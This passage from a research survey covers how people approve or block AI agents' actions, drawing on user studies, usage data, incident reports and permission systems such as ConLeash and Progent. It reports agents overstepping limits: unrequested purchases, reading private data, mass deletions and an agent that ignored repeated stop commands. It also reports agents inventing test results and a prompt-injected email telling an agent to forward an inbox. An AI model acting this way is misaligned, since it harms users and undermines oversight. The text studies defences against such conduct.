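The consequence screen took about twice as long as the conventional prompt. For someone who answers 50 prompts a day, the extra 17 seconds per prompt would add up to about 14 minutes. People also refused seven more of the 120 legitimate requests. That matters little when half of all requests are malicious, but if only one request in 10,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, they would refuse about 1,900 more legitimate requests for every unsafe approval the screen prevented. A company would therefore do better to reserve the screen for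 a few actions, such as sending files to outsiders.

### Using the same records to block actions

The people in this study saw consequence statements that the researchers knew to be correct. In a product, a program would have to work them out. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent's tools actually do and ignores the agent's own account. It also tracks the ancestry of each file, meaning all the data that went into it. If the agent makes a file *z* from the inputs *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>k</sub>, the monitor applies the rule:

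ancestry(*z*) ⊇ ancestry(*z*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(*z*<sub>k</sub>)

The new file inherits the history of every input, whether or not the agent used that input. So report.csv still counts as coming from the raw invoice rows after the agent renames or reformats it. Before an important action, the monitor compares this history with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown".

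The researchers then let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. They ran two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, as agents on 120 malicious tasks each. When every request went through, as it would with a user who approved everything, the agents carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 runs. When the monitor blocked violations and unknowns, the numbers fell to 6 and 7. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

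This reduction is much larger than any of the screens achieved, but it depends on good records. With some records missing, the monitor's detection rate for cumulative violations fell from 86.2% to 63.8%, and the agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks because the monitor blocked so many unknowns. Complete records would be hard to get with skills, because a script can read and combine files while the agent's tool record shows only that the script ran. Hossain and colleagues also tried attacks designed to avoid detection, which lowered the detection rate for cumulative violations to 75.0%.

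The monitor has little to enforce unless the user states a limit, such as "summary totals only." Without the user's instruction, it could only look for generally sensitive actions. It then caught 37.5% of cumulative violations, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases.

### Quicker checks and misplaced confidence

An earlier attempt to redesign the agent's log had a less encouraging result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, people used the existing log. Ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry saying the agent had added three items to a food order, although the browser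 showed only two.

The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent had approached the task reasonably.

With only 12 people, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. It still gives a reason to doubt that a clearer screen is automatically safer. Hossain and colleagues didn't test what people do when the consequence statement is wrong, and they warn that a confident but mistaken summary could lead people to approve something harmful.

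People who actively check an agent's work can also miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing an agent ran tests and inspected its output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they believed they had checked enough.

People can also avoid harm by giving up on the task. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on manipulative web pages, such as those designed to push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Human supervision made these tricks less successful in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because people ended a task as soon as the agent did something they hadn't expected. Counting only harmful actions would overstate the benefit of supervision, because it would leave out the abandoned tasks.

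### Standing rules in place of repeated prompts

Users could also decide in advance what an agent may do, and face fewer prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. They supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of sorting email, travelling to the airport and finishing the plans for a trip.

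The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach on the assistant's own initiative, with no attacker involved. For example, it tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, to read the user's bank transactions and to permanently delete an old timesheet.

Yan compared three designs:

- With per-action approval, 34 people allowed or refused each of the 18 actions.
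- With automatic review, 44 people decided only the 10 actions that a model had passed on to them. These included all seven cases of overreach.
- With standing rules, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. The program then applied their rules.

Standing rules gave the weakest protection, blocking about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for per-action approval and 54% for automatic review. After adjustment, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was 20.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.1 to 32.1. The gap with automatic review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants completed nearly all of the necessary actions under all three designs.

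The 54% doesn't measure how well a model blocks overreach by itself, because Yan's model could only allow an action or pass it to the person. It sent every case of overreach to the person, so people made all the refusals. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, can block an action without asking.

### "Ask" as the usual rule

The rules blocked so little because most of them left the decision for later. Of the 140 rules the 35 people wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories, so they still had to approve each action the rules covered.

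These 35 people faced 245 attempts at overreach in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 triggered prompts, and people approved 133 of them. So of the 148 unwanted actions that ran, 133 had a person's explicit approval.

People in this group approved each of the seven actions more often than people in the other two groups did. The table shows the share of prompts people approved.

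| Overreach | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
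| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of this difference is because people who chose "never" for private data didn't get a prompt about private messages, which left more lenient people in the last column. That can't explain all of it, because 19 of the 35 people in the whole standing-rules group (54%) let the assistant read their messages, compared with 35% with per-action approval.

Yan doesn't know why people who had set rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules were already protecting them, much as some people in the HAT-Lab experiment trusted the agent more after seeing a strong warning. Recruitment could also have affected the result, because Yan added more people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. But the gap was larger, at 25.0 points, among the 94 people who were originally randomly assigned, although only 16 of them had set rules.

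An approval in this study isn't always a mistake, because Yan counted anything outside the assigned task as overreach, and plenty of travellers would be happy for an assistant to confirm their flight. Participants' earlier answers provide better evidence of lapses. In 56 cases, a participant had said that the assistant should never do something, set the rule for that category to "ask", and later got a prompt for that kind of action. They approved it in 24 of them, though some may have changed their minds for good reasons.

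The private-data rules show how hard it is to choose a rule in advance. None of the necessary actions used private data, so "never" would have blocked all the overreach in that category and nothing necessary. But people couldn't know that when they set the rule, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". In the other three categories, "never" could block necessary actions, and it did block 11.

Standing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. People spent 129 seconds on decisions, including the time to set the rules, compared with 142 seconds when they approved each action. This difference could easily be due to chance. The time saved might grow over weeks of use, because people set the rules only once.

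A real product would also have to work out which rule applies to each tool. Yan built a prototype in which a model does this by reading the tool's name, description and list of inputs. With a "never" rule in place, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools in the banned category. Yan tested only tools with ordinary descriptions, not the misleading ones that someone writing a malicious skill would have good reason to use.

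### Reusable permissions with limits

Yan suggests narrower rules, such as always allowing messages to one particular person. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that offers such permissions. Suppose an agent asks to search a sales folder for prices. In many programs, "always allow" would let it use the same search tool on the user's whole home folder later. ConLeash can limit the permission to one file or to the sales folder, and it asks the user again if the agent tries to go beyond that.

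To do this, it describes each action by four properties: where the agent reads, where the result goes, whether the data is sensitive, and what the action changes. If *b* is the description of a new action and *g* is a permission the user has granted, the action runs without a prompt only when:

*b* ⊑ *g*

This means *b* is no broader than *g* in any of the four properties. Reading another file in the sales folder would pass, but deleting it wouldn't, because the permission covered only reading.

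Li, Khabra and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people, 13 of whom said they sometimes chose "always allow" just to get rid of prompts. Each person did three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary prompt. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. The higher rate with ConLeash is less alarming because its lasting permissions were narrower. Those permissions let 41.9% of actions run without a new prompt.

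The paper doesn't report how often people refused the harmful actions in these tasks. The experiment therefore shows that people are willing to use limited permissions, but not that they catch more of the dangerous requests. ConLeash also assumes that the outside tools aren't malicious, though some may be badly made, so the results provide little evidence about malicious skills.

People could also write bans in plain language, such as never sending a tax form to anyone. ConLeash turned these into fixed rules that a later approval couldn't override, and it correctly enforced 45 of 48. The failures came from vague wording, such as "don't touch my photos". The 16 people wrote specific bans more readily than Yan's participants chose "never", but the tasks told them to write a ban and described what needed protection. Users at home may not think of the right ban until something has gone wrong.

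Li, Khabra and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. By ConLeash's definition, 291 of the 1,435 actions went beyond what the user had already permitted. ConLeash detected 278 of these (95.5%), and Claude Code's auto mode stopped 6 (2.1%). They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to auto mode, which checks for dangerous actions and doesn't track the limits of earlier permissions. Many of the 291 actions were probably harmless, but in one session auto mode let an agent working on one project delete another project's folder.

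About one action in five crossed a limit, so developers using ConLeash would still see many prompts, and they might have to wait for them. The paper's headline delay of 8.2 milliseconds covers only the check against the rules. Before that, a model has to interpret the action, which took 4.69 seconds each time unless the answer was already stored.

Users also need a way to withdraw lasting permissions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The five commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026 mostly offered either frequent prompts or automatic review that the user could barely see or control. With Claude's chat program set to "Needs approval", for instance, Claude once created an email draft without asking and explained that it had inferred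 permission from the request. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no setting for withdrawing an old session's access to a folder.

### When to ask during a long task

Approval can also come at the wrong time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) studies agents that finish a long task before the user checks the result. If each step has a probability *p* of being right, the chance that all *n* steps are right is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. In the paper's eight-step shopping task, with 87.5% accuracy per step, that chance was about 34%. Checking after every step would catch errors early, but it could take longer than doing the shopping by hand.

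The researchers watched eight people deal with agents' errors and saw a common pattern. People confirmed whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, looked for the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited for the agent to redo the rest. From this they built a model of the best time to ask. If the last check was at step *i*, the expected time to finish when the next check comes at step *j* is:

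*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *F*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *R*(*m*) + *F*(*m* − 1)]

*C* is the time a check takes, and *P* is the chance that every step since *i* is right. The sum covers each step *m* where the first error could be. *Q*(*m*) is the chance that the first error is at *m*, *D*(*m*) is the time to find and correct it, and *R*(*m*) is the time to redo the steps from *m* to *j*. *F* is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step. The program works backwards from the end of the task and picks the *j* that gives the lowest total.

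Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, using simulated agents for shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Average time per task fell from 264.7 seconds with a single check at the end to 228.9 seconds with the schedule, a drop of 13.54%. The extra checks shortened the task by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the extra checks.

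Each of the paired trials contained an error, which favours checking early. On a task without errors, extra checks only add time, so the average saving would be smaller with a more reliable agent. The model therefore schedules fewer checks as accuracy rises.

A schedule that saves time doesn't necessarily prevent harm. The model assumes the agent can fix any error by redoing the step, which isn't true of sending a message or permanently deleting a file. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's expected accuracy. The model also assumes that all earlier steps are correct once a person has confirmed the current one. In the invoice example, a user who checked halfway might see a tidy spreadsheet and confirm it, and the agent would keep using the forbidden rows as if they had been approved.

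### Why the results can't be ranked

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes approval systems by features such as what the user approves, how much work each approval covers, what triggers the request and which answers the user can give. The four experiments changed different features and measured different outcomes.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Main outcome |
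|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Information on the screen | Forbidden actions that people approved |
| Yan | Who decides, and whether in advance | Unrequested actions that the system or person blocked |
| Li, Khabra and colleagues | Scope of a lasting permission | How often people granted one |
| Zhou and colleagues | Timing of checks | Time to finish the task correctly |

Only the studies by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan give a rate of bad approvals. People approved 24.2% of unsafe requests with Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen and about 40% of overreaching actions with Yan's per-action prompts. These rates aren't comparable, so they don't show that the consequence screen is the better design. Hossain and colleagues counted actions that broke an explicit instruction, while Yan counted actions that nobody had requested and that some people may have wanted.

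The setting matters a lot, even with conventional prompts. In three studies that asked people about one action at a time, they approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, 55.0% of the unsafe requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and about 40% of the overreaching actions in Yan's. That range of about 46 points is wider than the 31-point gap between the best and worst approval screens in Hossain and colleagues' study.

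Several differences between the studies could have caused it. Anthropic's testers had coding to do and saw only one dangerous command each. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to review requests, half of which were unsafe. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, and the instructions told people to act as if supervising a new assistant. All the screens in the two later studies would probably do worse in ordinary use, where attacks are much rarer.

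A fair ranking would need the same or similar people to judge the same requests under each design. Michael and Roesner describe Janus, a platform for comparing designs by common criteria. It includes an assistant that turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, tests with simulated users showed that a rule that suited one case might not fit the next.

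## Approval in everyday use: usage data, fault reports and interviews

Outside experiments, people answer an agent's requests while working on their own files, often against a deadline. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and Anthropic cites that rate as a reason to interrupt them less. That rate alone is very weak evidence of whether people would catch a dangerous request. Records of what users switch off, reports of damage and interviews with developers provide further evidence.

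### Commands and plans

An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate. If both posts counted prompts the same way, refusals have fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%. This could be because better models propose fewer bad commands or because users have grown tired of reading the prompts.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look harder at plans than at single commands. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found a similar pattern. The step in which the agent finishes planning and asks to begin work made up only 0.1% of almost two million tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before the agent stopped and replied. *SWE-chat* concludes that users often interrupt at that point.

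Rejecting a plan, however, is a different decision from refusing a command. A plan is readable prose about something the user cares about, and sending it back wastes little effort because the work hasn't started. Many of the rejected plans were probably safe, but the user wanted the work done another way. The 39% shows that people don't approve everything by reflex, but it doesn't show that they would recognise a dangerous command halfway through a task.

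### Prompts that never appear

The 97% figure covers only prompts that reach a user. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter rule is almost as permissive, since a Python program can delete files or send data. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule has a very broad one. Otherwise, about half do.

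A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission prompts switched off. 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Users who switch prompts off let everything through but aren't counted in the 97% approval rate. Users with a rule for routine commands see prompts mostly for unusual ones, which should be refused more often. Both effects should lower the approval rate among the remaining prompts, but it is still 97%.

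Some users may be supervising agents by interrupting them rather than approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can work well for code, which is usually easy to restore, but it is much less useful for email, because the agent may have sent the message before the user interrupts.

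### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade each one on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how severe the harm was, with 0 for something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live database and 10 for irreversible damage to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

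Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flagged. If each mode had the same number of sessions, and 63 in each caused serious harm, the two modes would be equally dangerous. The percentages would still be 6.3% and 2.4% if the systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the auto mode sessions. This could happen if the systems also flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked a dangerous attempt, which look alarming but contain no harm. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or the total for either mode.

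Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. Someone who looks after a live database may have kept manual approval because a mistake there would be serious. That person is also more likely to have a session with harm of severity 7, which usually requires a live system. Only randomly assigning sessions to the two modes would remove this problem.

The grading may also make auto mode look better than it is, because auto mode is itself a model and a model used as grader may overlook the same kinds of harm. And a harmful command in a manual session may have run under a standing rule, without anyone seeing a prompt for it.

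The result shows that serious, unrequested harm occurs in sessions where users are supposed to approve the agent's actions. It is much weaker evidence of how far automatic review reduces that harm.

### Reports of damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. Of these reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the others demonstrated an attack or described a weakness. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and checked its work.

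Problems with user review contributed to the faults in 105 reports (36%). In 80 of these, the program approved actions automatically, often because the user had switched prompts off. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. Six reports involved both problems.

Switching prompts on would not necessarily have prevented all 80 reported incidents, since many of these users might have approved the action anyway, as most of Anthropic's testers did. But some had switched off a protection that would have worked. One user of Cursor, a coding program, disabled its delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

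The uninformative prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a single file. The approval prompt showed a dense script that checked for the file, made the change and searched the result. It also included an option to stop asking about that editing command, which would have let the agent change other files the same way.

Reviewers weren't the main cause of damage. The model contributed to 168 reports, most often by doing something the user hadn't meant, such as deleting files when asked to archive them. The program around the model contributed to 218, for example by blocking its file tool from reading a protected file but still letting shell commands read it. Prompt injection contributed to only 21, but it may be more common than that, because people who don't notice that their data was stolen can't report it.

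Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was permanent. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but only after it was done. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as invented test results.

People are more likely to write about a lost project than about a file they restored in a minute, so the 40% probably overstates how often damage is permanent. The reports also can't show how often accidents happen, because nobody knows how many sessions ended safely or how many accidents users prevented by refusing a prompt.

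### An inbox deleted despite an instruction

In February 2026, OpenClaw began deleting emails without asking their owner, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had asked the agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to." Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident.

The screenshots show her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, the last time in capital letters, while it kept running commands that moved old mail to the trash. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was working on.

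Yue had first tried the same arrangement on a small test inbox, and The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it had worked there for weeks. Her real inbox was much larger. She said its size triggered compaction, in which the program condenses a long conversation to fit the model's context, and that her instruction to wait was lost. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she called it a "rookie mistake".

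Her explanation is plausible, but it comes from her alone. The accounts also differ on the damage. Ahmed quotes a speaker at a technology conference who said that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. None of the accounts establishes how many messages she permanently lost.

No approval prompt appeared, so Yue had not carelessly approved anything. Her safeguard was an instruction in the conversation, which Singapore's IMDA warns an agent may forget. A check enforced by the program itself would have waited for her answer, no matter how much of the conversation the model had lost.

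Her messages telling the agent to stop had the same weakness, because they were also text for the model to act on. A stop button that ends the running program doesn't depend on the model.

Even an enforced check could have led to approval fatigue if it had prompted her separately for each message in her huge inbox. A single request listing the messages would have given her what she originally asked for.

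Other agents besides OpenClaw also lose instructions this way. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which a user's instruction had dropped out of the model's context, and 38 in which the model ignored an instruction. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one that is no longer in its context.

### Written rules and enforced controls

Claude Code users often keep their standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files to see how many of their security rules Claude Code could enforce with a built-in control. By the strictest standard, 4.4% of the rules had a control that covered the whole rule. Under looser standards, the share rose to about 16%.

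For example, Claude Code can enforce a ban on a particular command by blocking it, but it has no built-in control for "never commit secrets", because its permission rules don't examine what a file contains. Both rules are plain sentences in the same file, and users can't tell from the file which one Claude Code can enforce. They can't tell from the wording either, since rules with "never" or "must" were often unenforceable too.

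A rule without a matching control may still have some protection, because the model may follow it or a company may check for violations with other software. Yan's search also missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of files. The study measures which controls were available and doesn't show how often agents broke the rules.

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 incidents from public fault reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In five, the user had relied on a written instruction as if the program enforced it. One user told Gemini CLI to show a list of old files before deleting them, but the agent deleted thousands of current notes that had no backup. The instruction had no punctuation and could be misread, but a pause enforced by the program before deletion would have exposed the misunderstanding.

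More often, in 17 of the incidents, the control was real but the user couldn't see its limits. One person's safety rules loaded only when Claude Code opened files with a particular tool, so they didn't apply when it edited files through shell commands. In three other incidents, the user understood the control correctly and it failed anyway. For example, Gemini CLI listed 14 prohibitions as active and still deleted a branch of a user's code, twice. An enforced check is therefore more dependable than a written instruction only if it covers the action and works.

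None of the 30 reports describes anyone noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 the user noticed only after damage had occurred. These counts make human review look worse than it is, because the selection largely excludes successful refusals. A user who refused a bad command at the prompt would usually have had no incident to report. One person chose and classified all the cases, and the sample can't show how common any of these failures are.

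In the reports, people who noticed a problem and tried to intervene fully contained it in six incidents, partly contained it in eight and failed in eight. In the rest, they didn't try or the report lacks this information. One user typed "STOP" during unwanted edits. The agent stopped editing, then reversed its changes without checking for unsaved work. Experienced users who interrupt instead of approving each step face the same risk.

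### How software practitioners decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115 more. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permission.

Nearly half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. The answers overlap because people handle different requests differently. Some look only at the file or command named in the prompt.

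Most participants said they check riskier requests more carefully, with 76.6% doing so when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. They were far more relaxed about access that was read-only or limited in scope.

Many also said there were permissions they would never grant:

- sensitive data (61.7%)
- email or other personal information (58.9%)
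- full administrator rights (56.1%)
- deletion (23.4%)

Fewer people ruled out deletion, perhaps because backups often make it reversible. Another 69.2% said they were less willing to allow deletion than other actions, though they would not necessarily refuse it.

Users also become less careful over time. A third of respondents (33.6%) reported this, and the true share is probably higher, since people may not notice the change or may not want to admit it. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another, with three hours left to deliver some work, said they would test the result and ship it without reading anything.

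Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Someone who allows the same kind of command 20 times may trust it, or may be tired or running late. A program that learned from those approvals could turn a few hurried decisions into a permanent permission.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found a harmless alternative or had done what they refused by other means. The researchers suggest separate options for refusing one action and for ruling out a whole approach. A user could then forbid the agent to read a password file, or forbid it to do anything that needs the password.

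These are people's descriptions of their own behaviour. The participants all worked in software and had volunteered, so they may care more about permissions than most users. People who install an email skill to get help with their email may not share their reluctance to give an agent access to it.

### Careless users or harmless requests

A 97% approval rate alone can't show whether people click without reading or whether nearly everything they see deserves approval. Anthropic favours the first explanation for many users but concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

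Let *b* be the share of prompts that a user ought to refuse, *d* the chance that the user refuses one of those, and *f* the chance that the user refuses a harmless one. Then:

share of prompts refused = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and people refuse 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they want the work done another way. They would approve 97.0% of all prompts if they never caught a dangerous one, and 96.9% if they caught every one. With so small a difference, it would be hard to tell from Anthropic's data whether people were catching dangerous prompts.

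The 3% refusal rate is equally hard to interpret. Users may have refused exactly the dangerous prompts, or every refusal may have had nothing to do with safety.

Tests with a known dangerous request give better evidence of carelessness. In one, Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of such requests. Practitioners' accounts are also evidence of carelessness, as are the users who let nearly any command run. But a standing rule that approves commands automatically isn't always careless, because reviewing each command would waste time in a closed-off environment with nothing valuable in it.

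Both explanations can be true at once, because people habituate to harmless requests. The many harmless prompts are then part of the problem, even though approving each one was correct.

Approval rates for each kind of action would be more informative than one overall rate. If practitioners do read deletion requests more carefully, they should refuse more of the unwanted ones. Anthropic hasn't published separate rates for deleting, sending and paying, or the time that people spend on each prompt. Those times would be useful because someone who decides on a long command in half a second is unlikely to have read it carefully.

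## System tests of narrow permissions and automatic review

Narrow permissions are set before a task starts and limit what the agent can do, so even a user who approves nearly every request is safe from actions the permissions rule out. Automatic review has a second model judge the agent's actions in the user's place. In tests, narrow permissions stopped most attacks that needed extra access, with little loss of speed or completed work, but they can't prevent harm that uses only the access the task needs. Automatic review can catch some of that harm, but in published tests of Claude Code it missed between 6% and 81% of the actions it should have blocked.

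### How programs enforce narrow permissions

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several points where a program can limit an agent: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the details of the call (such as a file, recipient or amount), how much of the result returns to the model, and how much authority the agent can pass to a helper agent.

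Microsoft advises companies to give each agent its own identity, a named human owner and a role built around one small task, with different roles for reading and for making changes. An agent that reads strangers' documents then cannot delete anything. Microsoft also warns that permissions to use email, files and a code store may look harmless one at a time, but together they let an agent combine data and act in ways that nobody authorised as a whole.

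A helper agent shouldn't get more permissions than the task allows. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system that sets a permission limit for the whole task before the agent has read any project files or tool results, so hostile text in them can't influence the limit. When the main agent delegates a job, it requests specific permissions for the helper, and these must fall within that limit.

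Limiting an agent to particular files or recipients requires checking every tool call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent has but, by default, don't authorise each use. Under those defaults, an agent with an email tool can email anyone.

Passwords and access keys can be kept outside the agent. For example, when the agent asks to send an email, a separate program checks the request, adds the user's credentials and passes it on. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however it reasons. Credentials can also expire when the task ends, which limits what a thief can do with them. Microsoft points out that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice.

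A sandbox restricts the files and programs a script can reach. A proxy, a program that handles all outgoing traffic, can refuse connections to any address that isn't on a list. Neither depends on recognising an attack. But an address on the list can still receive data the user wanted to keep private. Anthropic also notes that sandboxes take work to maintain because each new capability needs its own settings.

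Agents are poorly suited to enforcing narrow permissions on themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

### An invoice skill with broad and narrow permissions

Suppose a skill adds up a month's invoices and emails the total to the user's accountant. It needs only a few permissions:

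- to read the folder that contains November's invoices
- to run its own script in a sandbox with no network access
- to return three values from the script: the total, the currency and the number of invoices
- to send one email with those values to the accountant's address within the next ten minutes (**needs a person's approval**)

The program that sends the email holds the password, so neither the skill nor the agent has it. The skill also runs in a separate agent with no other tools. Confining only the script wouldn't be enough, because a hostile SKILL.md could direct an agent with wider access to use that access.

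With broad permissions, the skill has full access to the user's account, as skills on a personal computer often do. The table compares what a hostile version could do in each case.

| Hostile action | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Read tax returns or saved passwords | Possible | Blocked by the sandbox |
| Upload the invoices to an outside server | Possible | Blocked, no network access |
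| Delete or change the invoices | Possible | Blocked, read-only folder |
| Search or delete the user's email | Possible | Blocked, no such tool |
| Email a stranger | Possible | Blocked, fixed recipient |
| Use the email account next week | Possible | Blocked, permission has expired |
| Send the accountant a false total | Possible | **Still possible** |

The same limits apply if the skill isn't malicious but one of the invoices contains a hostile instruction. The program can block a forbidden action without identifying what caused it.

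A false total gets through because sending a total is the skill's job, and file and network rules can't check whether the sum is right. The limit on the email's contents also matters because a skill that could write free text could send private invoice details or a false payment request in the user's name, even if it could email only an approved recipient.

Sending the email is therefore the step a person should confirm. The user should see the recipient, the exact text and the invoices behind the total, because a prompt that said only "Email the accountant?" would give them no reason to refuse. One careful check a month is unlikely to cause approval fatigue.

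Narrow permissions make the skill less flexible. The skill will leave out an invoice that is in last month's folder. If an invoice is in a foreign currency, the script can't look up the exchange rate, so the user has to supply it or allow access to one more address.

### Attacks that narrow permissions stopped

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its inputs. A model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first rules allow only a search for that email. One task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains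 an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks the agent's attempt to do this because no rule allows it to send email.

The model that writes the rules might be fooled too, so Progent doesn't let it widen them unnoticed. If *P* is the set of calls that the current rules allow and *P*′ is the set that the proposed rules would allow, the change takes effect automatically only when:

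*P*′ ⊆ *P*

A logic-checking program, not a language model, checks whether the new rules would let the agent do anything the old ones didn't. If they would, a person or a fixed setting must approve the change.

On AgentDojo, a set of prompt injection tests in banking, travel, Slack and office work, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, Progent accepted every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions to imitate a careless user, so the protection didn't depend on anyone reading a confirmation prompt. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.
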